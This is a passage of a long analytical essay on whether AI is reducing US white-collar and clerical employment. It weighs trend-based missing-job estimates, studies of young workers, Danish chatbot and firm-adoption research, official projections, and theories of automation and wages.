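The most recent large count, in the November 2026 report *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, puts white-collar employment in the United States at about 31.9 million. It would be about 33.4 million if it had followed its 2005–19 trend. The report is by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Total employment therefore rose by about 3.7 million.

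The researchers say the workers are missing because employers never hired them, not because they were dismissed. When an office shrinks by not replacing everyone who leaves, layoff figures don't change, and the people who would have got the jobs, who are often young, never find out. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements that were for entry-level posts was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026. If the average was 20 in every 100 advertisements, that means 18 or 19 in that year. In the economy as a whole, the share hardly changed.

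The new report seems to count workers by their employer's sector rather than by the work they do. The Burning Glass Institute's *1 big thing* (2026) lists the core white-collar sectors as finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services. These sectors employ roughly 32 million people, about a fifth of American workers, which matches the new report's total.

On this definition, the builders' merchant's bookkeeper isn't a white-collar worker, because the merchant is in wholesale or retail trade. "Professional and business services" covers security firms, cleaning companies and temporary-staffing agencies, so the definition does include a contractor's security guard and an agency worker who spends the day in a warehouse. If the merchant cuts the bookkeeping job and an accounting firm hires somebody to do the work, the white-collar count rises by one, although the number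 of office jobs hasn't changed. Counting by occupation gives far more white-collar workers, about 88 million on the wider definition used earlier and 69 million on the narrower one.

A count by occupation also shows a small decline. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has picked out 18 occupations that it expects AI to affect, including several kinds of secretary, procurement clerks and customer service representatives. In the Bureau's employer survey, their combined number fell by 0.2 per cent in the year to May 2025, while all jobs grew by 0.8 per cent, according to Gizmodo's *American Jobs with AI Exposure Really Are Starting to Disappear, Data Show*. The number of customer service representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8 per cent. The number of medical secretaries rose, probably because more patients mean more appointments to book. Without them, the group shrank by 1.6 per cent. These figures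 are weak evidence of a one-year change, because each year's estimate reuses most of the survey answers behind the previous one.

### Three trend lines

The estimated number of missing jobs depends heavily on the years used to calculate the trend. Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, had already published two higher estimates.

| Years that set the trend | Compared with | Missing jobs |
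|---|---|---|
| 2005–19 | Autumn 2026 | 1.5 million |
| 2010–19 | Early 2026 | 2.3 million |
| 2015–19 | Early 2026 | About 3 million |

The first trend includes the recession of 2008–09, which lowers its average growth. The second starts just after that recession, when employers were about to rehire. The third has no recession in it at all. In Levanon, *Three Million Missing Jobs*, the argument for the third is that employment in these sectors grew at a remarkably steady 1.9 per cent a year from 2015 to 2019, which suggests a lasting rate. Five good years are still a demanding standard for a period that includes a pandemic. (The estimate of 3 million also uses an official series that includes real estate, so it may cover slightly more jobs.)

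The shortfall can also be estimated without using an earlier trend, by comparing the white-collar sectors with the rest of the private sector. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that employment in the white-collar sectors fell by 1.9 per cent after its peak in November 2022, while other private employment grew by 4.1 per cent. If the white-collar sectors had grown as fast, they would have had about 2 million more jobs by early 2026. This comparison starts at the peak, so it exaggerates the loss if employers had too many staff at the time. All the methods find a shortfall, but its size is uncertain by a factor of two.

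### Over-hiring, interest rates or AI?

According to the November report, AI may not explain the whole gap. Other possible causes it lists are higher interest rates and the end of the hiring boom that followed the pandemic.

Over-hiring probably explains some of the fall. White-collar employment was about 32.6 million in April 2023. If the report's trend line rises by 1 per cent a year to reach 33.4 million now, it was at about 32.3 million in April 2023, so employment was roughly 300,000 above it. But a correction should have stopped near the line, and employment fell to 1.5 million below it. On Levanon's steeper trend, employment had only just caught up by late 2022, so employers had no excess staff to cut.

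Of Levanon's 3 million missing jobs, the information sector accounts for about 246,000, financial activities for 735,000, and professional and business services for 2 million. This breakdown also doesn't fit the usual explanation that technology companies hired too many people in 2021. Staffing agencies may account for part of the 2 million, and the jobs they lost weren't necessarily office jobs.

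High interest rates discourage mortgages, company takeovers and investment in new software, all of which create work for office workers. Levanon argues that a gap with temporary causes should close as conditions settle, but the gap was still widening in early 2026. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that AI is the cause. Moving work abroad, for example, would also leave a lasting gap.

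The main problem with the AI explanation is timing. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the month these sectors peaked, and no large company could have reorganised around it within weeks. Axios describes a sequence that seems more likely. In 2023 companies cut back after hiring too many people. They then simplified and automated work to cope with fewer staff, and found they could keep saving on labour. By 2025 and 2026 they either saw AI extending those savings or expected it to soon.

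Output in these sectors kept growing throughout. In the first section's equation, the quantity of work wasn't fixed, but it grew more slowly than hours per unit fell. If output grew because services became cheaper, this fits inelastic demand. If it grew because the economy was growing, demand was even less responsive to price.

### Openings and payrolls in autumn 2026

The most recent monthly figures are mixed. From September to October 2026, job openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, according to Irwin (2026) in *Job openings jump in AI-vulnerable fields*. Total openings rose by 214,000, so openings in all other industries combined must have fallen by about 56,000. The economy-wide openings rate was 4.6 per cent, the highest since May 2024.

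The rise in openings is some evidence against the view that white-collar hiring has ended. But an employer can advertise a vacancy for months without hiring anyone, and the hiring rate across the economy stayed at 3.4 per cent. The layoff rate stayed at 1 per cent, near its historic low. One month's rise is also little evidence that a decline of more than three years has ended.

The openings had not turned into jobs by November. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reports that financial activities lost 5,000 jobs that month and had 129,000 fewer than at their peak in May 2025. Finance kept adding jobs until that peak, so over-hiring in 2021 and 2022 is a poor explanation for its losses since. Employment in information and in professional and business services hardly changed in November. Total payroll employment fell by 6,000, far too little to distinguish from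 no change in this survey, after an average monthly gain of 67,000 over the previous year.

Unemployment fell from 4.5 to 4.0 per cent in the year to November, but not because more people were working. The share of adults with a job slipped from 59.6 to 59.3 per cent, and the labour force, which includes people looking for work, shrank by about a million. Some of the shortfall in jobs against the 2010s trend may therefore reflect a shortage of workers, since that trend assumes the supply of people keeps growing. A shortage can't explain all of it, because employers outside the white-collar sectors added 4.4 million workers. Unemployment among graduates aged 25 and over fell from 2.9 to 2.4 per cent, which would be unlikely if demand for experienced office workers had collapsed.

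### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that AI affects hiring comes from three economists at Stanford University. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), they use records from ADP, which handles the pay of one in six American workers. They rank occupations by exposure, a score for how much of the work language models could help with, and divide them into five groups. They compare employment in the two most exposed groups with that in the other three.

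*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports no widespread loss of jobs across workers of all ages. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew by about 10 per cent in less exposed ones. If employment in November 2022 is set at 100, those changes give indexes of about 89 and 110, which produces the paper's headline gap of 19 per cent. The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

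The 19 per cent gap compares young people's employment in exposed occupations with their employment in other occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19 per cent of their jobs have disappeared. Their total employment could be unchanged. If there were 100 young workers in each group, and ten who would have become accounts assistants trained as dental assistants instead, the groups would become 90 and 110. The gap would be 18 per cent, although all 200 people would have jobs. The actual changes, a fall of 11 per cent in exposed occupations and a rise of 10 per cent in the others, are similar, though the two groups in the study may differ in size.

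Several details do point towards AI. The losses are mostly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they use it to help with tasks they do themselves. Employment has fallen for young people in occupations that depend on written-down knowledge, and risen for experienced people in those that depend on knowledge from practice. In a bookkeeping office, written-down knowledge would include the rules for posting a deposit, and knowledge from practice would include which supplier always sends the wrong total. The pattern also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations, or adjust for how much interest rates and remote work affected each job.

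Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates" and list serious weaknesses. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of it appeared before generative AI was in wide use. It is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. When they adjust for changes in each firm's overall hiring, the result depends more on the exact method than it did in earlier versions of the paper.

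In Census Bureau research, Tucker used government records instead of ADP's and also found less hiring of young people in exposed industries right after ChatGPT came out. But the Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that, after adjustment, some of these trends may have started before ChatGPT. If so, AI may have sped up a change that was already under way, or had little to do with it.

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) supports the finding about hiring and shows why total employment can look stable. In exposed occupations, employment of people under 30 fell by about 8 per cent. They hold about a quarter of the jobs, so this lowers total employment there by only about 2 per cent, which is hard to tell from no change. Unemployment among these young workers didn't rise, though it would have if firms had been dismissing them. Among those without degrees, fewer people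 moved into these occupations from not working, but those already in them were no more likely to leave.

### Chatbots in Danish offices

Some people in an exposed occupation may never use AI. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard avoided this problem by asking Danish workers whether they used chatbots and linking the answers to official records of their pay and hours.

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found that most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots, that workers reported benefits, and that new AI-related tasks were widespread. Yet they found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, either for individual workers or for whole workplaces. Their method compares changes over time, so if the earnings of chatbot users and similar non-users both rise by 6 per cent over two years, the estimated effect is zero.

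An earlier version of Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* used surveys from 2023 and 2024 that covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations. Accountants were among them, according to FlowingData (2025), and no occupation showed a significant change in earnings or hours. The revised version rules out effects larger than 2 per cent after two years. The result is the same for heavy users, early adopters, workplaces that invested heavily and early-career jobs.

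That is much better evidence about actual use than an exposure score, but changes within the 2 per cent limit could still matter. American clerical employment fell by nearly 1 per cent a year between 2000 and 2023, or about 2 per cent every two years. If chatbots had doubled that rate, a study with that limit might not have detected it.

The comparison also misses any effect shared by users and non-users. If an insurer uses chatbots in one department and freezes recruitment in every department, both groups keep their hours, and the people it doesn't recruit appear in neither group. The workplace results should reflect some of this, because a firm that stops hiring will record fewer total hours. The findings also describe the first two years of chatbots, when most people used them to draft text or look things up. Humlum says in RFBerlin's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* that looking only at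 headline employment and wages will miss a transformation that has already begun.

Freelance work responded faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study in which the number of writing jobs on an online platform had fallen by 2 per cent, and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent, four months after ChatGPT's release. In another, demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply, but demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24 per cent. A client can drop a freelancer after any job, whereas a salaried clerk usually stays until the employer reorganises the office. Freelance markets may therefore show early what will happen to salaried jobs, or freelancers may simply be easier to replace.

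### Firms that pay for AI

An American study of 21,559 firms seems to show job gains. In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) used payments recorded by Ramp, a company that processes business spending, to see when each firm started buying AI. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. They estimated the number of employees from online professional profiles collected by Revelio Labs.

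Kharazian and colleagues compared each firm that had adopted AI with firms that would adopt it later. Comparing adopters with firms that never adopt would be misleading, because adopters were already growing faster. The researchers made the comparison separately for the third of adopters that spent the most per employee and for the rest, and adjusted for sector.

| | Lighter spenders | Heaviest spenders |
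|---|---|---|
| Firms | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average staff before adoption | 193 | 27 |
| AI spending per employee, per month | $2.78 | $33.67 |
| Change in all staff | −0.6% (could be chance) | +10.2% |
| Change in entry-level staff | −1.7% (could be chance) | +12.0% |
| Change in administrative staff | −0.1% (could be chance) | +7.8% |
| Change in finance staff | −1.2% (could be chance) | +4.6% (borderline) |

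These are averages over the first two years. For the heaviest spenders, the estimate grows from about 7 per cent after six months to 21 per cent after a year and 32 per cent after 18 months. Kharazian and colleagues suggest that firms need time to learn how to use AI.

The effect seems too large for AI spending alone to explain. The average heavy spender has 27 employees and pays roughly $900 a month for AI, yet the estimate implies that this led it to employ eight or nine more people within 18 months. Investors' money could explain both the spending and the hiring, since a young company that has just raised money is likely to buy AI tools and hire staff in the same year. About a third of adopters had venture-capital backing, compared with a tenth of firms that never adopted. Comparing early adopters with later ones helps only if the later ones didn't also adopt AI when their own growth picked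 up. In three of the 11 earlier months that Kharazian and colleagues checked, the heaviest spenders' employment already differed measurably from that of the comparison firms.

The measure of intensity may add to the problem. It is AI spending in the first three months divided by the number of staff just before adoption. If a firm doubles its staff in those months and buys a licence for each newcomer, its spending per employee looks twice as high. Fast-growing firms are therefore more likely to be among the heaviest spenders.

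Small firms also account for nearly all the gains. Based on the averages in the table, the heaviest spenders employed about 44,000 people and the lighter ones about 768,000. The 10.2 per cent gain in the first group is about 4,500 jobs, while the margin of error in the second, about 3 percentage points either way, is about 24,000 jobs. AI adopters as a whole could therefore have gained or lost jobs, though this calculation is rough because the study gives each firm equal weight. By sector, the increase is statistically clear only in information, which includes software companies. In finance and insurance, the estimate for the heaviest spenders is a loss of about 3 per cent, which could be chance.

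Even if AI did cause the growth, some of the new jobs may only have replaced jobs at competitors. The paper's claim that its results "counter predictions that AI adoption will lead to broad job loss" goes further than the evidence allows.

NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports that 69 per cent of firms used AI but that it had had little effect on employment so far, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior managers in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. American executives expected AI to raise productivity by 2.25 per cent over the next three years and reduce headcount by only 1.2 per cent (Atlanta Fed, 2026).

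If productivity means output per worker, the executives' expectations of 2.25 per cent higher productivity and 1.2 per cent fewer workers imply about 1 per cent more output. If output were fixed, headcount would have to fall by 2.2 per cent. The executives therefore expect to use a little under half of the productivity gain to produce more and the rest to employ fewer people. They expect the amount of work to grow, but not by enough to save every job. However, they were making predictions about their own firms, and couldn't easily allow for what customers or former employees would do elsewhere.

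### Accountants with more clients

The evidence on accounting itself is thinner. The Danish results show no clear change in accountants' pay or hours, and the increase in finance staff at the American firms is small and statistically borderline. Neither study measures the amount of accounting that customers bought.

Evidence that AI saves accountants time, or lets each of them serve more clients, doesn't show whether the number of accounting jobs has fallen. Suppose a town has ten accountants with 40 clients each, and software lets each accountant handle 50. The town needs only eight accountants if it still has 400 clients, but all ten if it now has 500. In both cases, a researcher who followed only the accountants still at work would find that each served 25 per cent more clients and that none had lost a job. To tell the cases apart, researchers would have to count all the town's clients,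 including those who had no accountant before.

Firms can also use extra capacity to do better work for existing clients, such as more detailed accounts or earlier month-end reports. This extra output supports jobs only if it takes people's time and somebody pays for it. A firm that finishes its clients' accounts a week sooner for the same fee improves its service but earns no more to spend on wages.

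### What the official projections assume

Official projections seem to show clerical jobs declining while employment elsewhere grows. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts that office and administrative support will lose 752,100 jobs between 2025 and 2035, a fall of 4.0 per cent and the largest loss of any major occupational group. Over the same period, total employment is forecast to grow by 3.5 per cent, from 170.3 million jobs to 176.2 million. Someone could easily cite these figures as evidence that the economy will replace the lost office jobs.

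The projection can't be evidence of that, because the Bureau assumes it. The Bureau projects the size of the labour force in 2035 and assumes full employment, with only the usual number of people between jobs. Those two steps largely fix the total, and the rest of the method divides it among industries and occupations. If the Bureau decided that software would remove another million clerks, its labour force figure for 2035 would not change, so the total would stay at about 176 million and the projection would show a million more jobs in other occupations.

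Total employment grew by 10.9 per cent between 2015 and 2025, about three times as fast as the Bureau expects for the next decade. The projected slowdown doesn't show that AI will slow job growth, because the Bureau's method ties total employment to the supply of workers.

The Bureau also assumes that technology will advance at the same pace as in the past. It says that if AI sped up productivity growth equally in every industry, its projections would show more output but the same number of jobs. If AI raised productivity more in some industries than in others, jobs would shift between them, but the Bureau has no data to estimate this. It adds that if technology advances much faster than in the past, its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results".

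The Bureau's projections for separate occupations are more informative, because they reflect its staff's research on how each kind of work is changing. The Bureau expects AI to create work as well as remove it. It projects 34.6 per cent more data scientists, and 926,700 more jobs in professional, scientific and technical services, partly because of demand for AI systems and advice. The projected gain in that industry is larger than the expected loss of clerical jobs, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because one covers an industry, which also employs clerks, and the other covers an occupation.

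The Bureau projects a loss of 752,100 clerical jobs over ten years, or about 75,000 a year. That looks cautious compared with the loss of roughly 200,000 a year between 2000 and 2023. The Bureau expects the decline to slow by more than half even as AI takes over more of the work. It says it adjusts for new technology only where there is convincing evidence of a lasting change, and it advises readers to pay more attention to the direction of a projection than to the exact figure.

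## Does the answer change if AI can also do the new office jobs?

When dial telephones replaced operators, young women who might have taken those jobs became typists and waitresses. No machine could do that work for less than they charged. Other recoveries from automation also depended on people having money to spend on something else, and on other people still being the cheapest way to produce it. That may not hold with AI, because a system that takes over bookkeeping may also be able to do the work that bookkeepers would have moved to.

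### New tasks and new job titles

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have developed the best-known theory of how work recovers from automation. Suppose the builders' merchant starts using software to handle its invoices. The bookkeeper has less to do, which is the displacement effect. Lower costs let the merchant cut prices and sell more timber, so the yard needs another driver, which is the productivity effect. The merchant also starts selling online and hires somebody to run the website, which is a new kind of job. In this theory, new tasks make up for the older ones that machines take over.

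Firms in the model have a reason to invent new tasks, because displaced workers become cheaper to hire. The new tasks are more complex than the old ones, and people do them better than machines. Susskind (2021), in *Technological Unemployment*, points out that the model simply assumes this last part. (Daniel Susskind is an economist at Oxford and King's College London.)

New kinds of work have been common. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) compared the job titles that Americans wrote on census and survey forms with the Census Bureau's official list, which grows when enough people report a new title. Between 2011 and 2023, 18.3 per cent of workers were in jobs that had joined the list since 1970, such as artificial intelligence specialist and conference planner. In 1950, 7.2 per cent were in jobs that had joined it since 1930. The share of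 workers in new jobs therefore grew at about the same pace per decade in both periods.

A new job title isn't necessarily an extra job, since a web designer may have replaced a typesetter. If 18.3 per cent of today's workers have new titles, that is about 30 million people, while total employment has risen by 66 million since 1980. Even if every job with a new title was an extra one, more than half of the growth came from occupations that already existed in 1970.

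New jobs have also shifted away from clerical work. In 1950, more than four in ten people in new jobs did production or clerical work. Now more than four in ten do professional or managerial work. New jobs for people without degrees are increasingly in health and personal services, which tend to pay less.

Autor and colleagues find that workers whose job titles date from 2000–18 earn about 5 per cent more than similar people in the same occupation, industry and county. Workers whose titles date from the 1970s earn no more, probably because their skills were scarce at first and then spread. The list of job titles was last updated in 2018, so the study can't show whether generative AI is creating new work as earlier technologies did.

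### More work, but a smaller share for people

Susskind accepts that a richer economy will need more work, including kinds nobody has thought of yet, but he doubts that people will do enough of it. Better tools make workers more productive, cheaper goods leave customers with more to spend, and new products need somebody to make them. Each of these raises demand for workers only if people can do the work for less than a machine. As machines take on more tasks, they displace more workers and leave fewer jobs for those workers to move into.

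Suppose firms in a town buy 1,000 hours of office work a week, measured by how long a person would take, and people do 900 of those hours. Some years later the firms buy 3,000 hours' worth a week, but people do only a fifth of it, so their hours fall from 900 to 600 even though the amount of work has tripled. People would have needed to do 30 per cent of the work to keep their 900 hours.

Susskind doesn't assume that the amount of work is fixed, so pointing out that it isn't doesn't answer him. In Krugman's parable, workers who stop making hot dogs find jobs making buns. But if a machine can make buns for less than a worker's wage, those jobs don't exist, however many buns people eat. Autor and colleagues concede that the traditional argument is "not as ironclad as it may appear", because a machine can reduce demand for labour just by doing the necessary tasks more cheaply.

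Susskind has used driving as an example, according to HRM, an Australian magazine about managing staff. Satellite navigation helps professional drivers, who no longer need to memorise a city, but a self-driving car doesn't need a driver. Both can make taxi rides cheaper and more popular, but human drivers get the extra work only with satellite navigation.

Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that people differ from horses, which tractors and cars put out of work, because people can learn complex new tasks while horses could only pull loads. Susskind answers that horses became cheap too, but nobody invented new tasks for them, because machines had become better at nearly everything horses could do.

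Much of this disagreement is about how quickly AI will learn new jobs. People can build careers in a job that takes AI twenty years to learn, but few will train for one that takes it a year.

Susskind's evidence that this has begun is weak. He compares AT&T, which was America's most valuable company in 1964 and had 758,611 employees, with Apple, which had 132,000 in 2018. But Apple pays other firms to make its products, and total employment grew enormously between those years. *A World Without Work* (Susskind 2026), his most recent statement of the argument, describes a gradual "withering" of demand for human work as possible but not inevitable.

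### What would the remaining work pay?

Even if AI becomes better than people at everything, computing power will be limited, and firms that use it for one task can't use it for another at the same time. It then makes sense to leave people the tasks at which they are least far behind AI. Economists call this comparative advantage. It is a good reason to expect that people will still have useful work, but it doesn't guarantee them a good wage.

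A bookkeeping clerk on the median American salary earns about $24 an hour. Suppose the clerk can enter ten invoices an hour or settle three disputes with suppliers, and AI can do either job as well for 20 cents an invoice or $5 a dispute. No employer will pay the clerk more than $2 an hour to enter invoices or $15 an hour to settle disputes. The clerk will specialise in disputes, as comparative advantage predicts, and take a pay cut of more than a third. If the cost of computing halves, the most the clerk can earn falls to $7.50 an hour.

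Autor and colleagues note that if machines eventually did every task, pay would fall to the cost of renting a machine to do the same work, which might not be enough to live on. Employment could fall long before that, because some people would stop looking for work as pay dropped, and minimum-wage laws would prevent employers from hiring others at the lower pay.

### If machines can do nearly everything

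*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do all valuable work, given enough computing power. Some of this work is a bottleneck, meaning output can't keep growing unless people or machines do more of it, or its price rises without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, delivering goods and making decisions. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can keep growing without more of it. He suggests hospitality, design and customer support as examples.

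In Restrepo's model, bottlenecks, the essential tasks that AI can't yet do, can protect jobs for a while, and people with the necessary skills may earn a large premium. But computing power grows while the number of people doesn't, so leaving a bottleneck to people alone would hold back everything else. Firms therefore gain a great deal by automating bottlenecks, and in the long run they automate all of them.

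If all work is a bottleneck, the economy ends up with a simple sum:

output = A × (Q + H)

Q is the amount of computing power, H is the amount it would take to replace everyone's work, and A is the output from one unit of computing power. Total wages are A × H. The results below are for A = 1 and H = 100.

| Computing power | Output | Total wages | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
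| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Output grows fiftyfold from the top row to the bottom, but wages don't change, and nearly all the new income goes to whoever owns the computers.

Restrepo also proves that total wages can't fall below those of an economy without AI, as long as labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. But the economy he uses for comparison has no computing power at all, so wages could still fall from today's level. One group of workers could also lose a great deal even if total wages rose. The model assumes that everyone works at whatever wage the market sets, so it can't be used to predict unemployment.

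By the figures Restrepo cites, computing power would have to grow by a factor of 80,000 to 8 million to match the world's human brains, which would take about 16 to 23 years if it doubled every year. But clerical work doesn't need as much computing as a whole brain. VisiCalc did a day's sums in seconds on an Apple II, so the limit on clerks' pay could take effect much sooner.

How workers fare during the transition depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, firms first automate the tasks that need the least of it, and workers move gradually to other tasks. If firms instead lack a program that can do a task, a breakthrough can cut pay suddenly, especially for workers who have no other task to move to.

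Some supplementary work may stay with people. According to a summary of Restrepo's paper in Fortune (2026), much human work may not be important enough to be worth automating, and computers might have better uses, such as research into fusion energy. In the model, people keep this work only because they cost less than the computing power that could replace them. Customer support is an odd example of such work, since firms are already automating it.

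*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) is less reassuring. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do all the work people do. In the paper's model, AI gradually masters more complex tasks. People always have work if there is no limit to how complex useful tasks can be and enough of them are very complex. If there is a limit and AI reaches it, wages collapse.

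Korinek and Suh think wages can also fall before then if automation outpaces investment. Clerks who move to hospitals or building sites need wards and equipment to work with. If automation displaces people faster than employers can build and equip new workplaces, too many people will compete for the available jobs.

### Signatures, trust and meetings

One critic of predictions of mass job losses, writing for the American think tank AEI, argues that an AI that can draft a legal brief can't replace a law firm. Clients also pay for judgement and trust, and somebody has to take responsibility for decisions. That is true, but the need for a responsible person may protect very few hours of work. Suppose an accountant spends 20 hours on a client's accounts, and AI can do everything except two hours of checking and signing. One accountant can then serve ten times as many clients. Unless demand grows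 tenfold, the profession needs fewer accountants, even though the law still requires one to sign each client's accounts.

Customers may prefer a person for other reasons. Restrepo questions whether parents would keep a sick child from a better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". Perhaps they wouldn't, but Susskind accepts that people may still want a person to care for them in old age or make them a suit. This preference is much weaker in bookkeeping, where clients may like talking to the accountant but hardly any care who recorded the invoices.

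*Will artificial intelligence kill off the desk job?* (The Irish Times, 2026) suggests that offices might also need more people to coordinate the extra output. The history of clerical work supports this, since industries with a more complex division of labour employed more clerks. Coordination can even grow faster than output. Five teams make ten pairs that may need to talk, and ten teams make 45. But Susskind's argument applies to coordination too. If AI handles nine-tenths of the contact among ten teams, people are left with the equivalent of 4.5 pairs, down from ten with five teams.

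### Clerks, analysts and Deming's forecast

AI can now do much of the research and analysis in a professional office, as well as the clerical work. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with AI could do most of what the White House Council of Economic Advisers did when he ran it with a staff of 35. The staff, who ranged from recent graduates to experienced academics, advised the President and wrote public reports.

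This is one manager's judgement, not an experimental result, and many of Furman's friends and former colleagues disliked an earlier version of it, but few people know the job better. To keep all 35 people busy at the new rate, the Council would have to produce three and a half times as much, even though it advises only one President. Furman says repeating the Council's past work is different from working out what it should do next, which may need more people. He also worries about junior staff, who learn by doing the work that AI can now take over.

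In Forked Lightning (c. 2024), Deming forecasts different futures for clerks and analysts. He predicts that clerical jobs will eventually disappear, though it may take half a century, because they exist to store and pass on information, which AI will do for almost nothing. He compares them with farm jobs, which mostly disappeared because people need only so much food.

Deming was less sure that AI would replace people who analyse information to improve decisions. He thought that AI was best at tasks with many examples in its training data, while people could reason well from very little. Someone who used AI and knew when to overrule it might therefore do better than a person or AI alone. Furman's estimate makes this a less convincing defence of most analysts' jobs. Deming's reasoning may explain why Furman would keep ten people, but the other 25 would need different work.

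Deming's other reason was competition between firms. If two retailers use the same AI to decide where to open shops, each one's best choice depends on the other's, and he expected the firm with the better person in charge to win. He also thought AI would always be slightly out of date because it learns from past data. That matters less now that AI agents can look up current information. His point about competition is still reasonable, but it supports having a good manager at each firm rather than a department of analysts.

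Deming said he was extrapolating from what he could see at the time. His forecast for clerical jobs still looks sound, and the change may take less than half a century. His doubt that AI would replace analysts looks weaker, at least as a prediction about how many analysts firms will employ.

Analysts' jobs could also survive in a different form. As with Autor and Thompson's two kinds of clerk, much depends on whether machines take over the easier or the harder part of the job. Spell-checkers took over the easier part of proofreading, and between 1980 and 2018 the number of American proofreaders fell by 60 per cent while their hourly pay rose by 44 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in other occupations. When satellite navigation took over an expert part of taxi driving, the number of drivers rose by 249 per cent and their pay by 16 per cent. If AI does the difficult analysis and leaves people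 to check facts and talk to clients, there may be plenty of analysts on lower pay. If it can do those tasks as well, neither example is much help in predicting what will happen to analysts.

### Full employment as a goal

If private employers don't need enough people, governments could pay for more jobs. Gene Sperling, who was an economic adviser to Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden, argues in *On AI* (2026) that full employment should be the goal if AI causes heavy job losses. He opposes a universal basic income, which would give everyone the same regular payment, and similar plans for an "AI dividend". He thinks adopting them would mean accepting joblessness, undervaluing the purpose people find in work, and using up money that could create jobs. He also argues that full employment helps workers win higher pay.

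In *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, Sperling proposes public funding for jobs in care, education and helping people back into work. As an illustration, he suggests 20 million jobs at $75,000 each, which is more jobs than all American clerical jobs today. This would cost $1.5 trillion a year, about half as much as the basic income plans he criticises. He argues that the need for this work already exists. For example, American schools have only one psychologist for every 1,127 pupils.

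The proposal avoids part of Susskind's problem, because a government can choose to employ a person even where a machine would be cheaper. It also differs somewhat from Monsieur Simiot's gap in the railway, if the new carers and teachers do something people need. But it depends on taxing enough of the gains from AI and on people wanting these jobs, and a 55-year-old bookkeeper may not want to become a carer. It would also restore total employment rather than office employment.

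Public spending has led to new kinds of work before. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* describes the large factories the American government commissioned during the Second World War. By 1950, the share of workers in new kinds of jobs was 0.35 percentage points higher in the counties that got these factories than in similar counties. That gain is small next to the national share of 7.2 per cent, and it came when factories still needed many workers.
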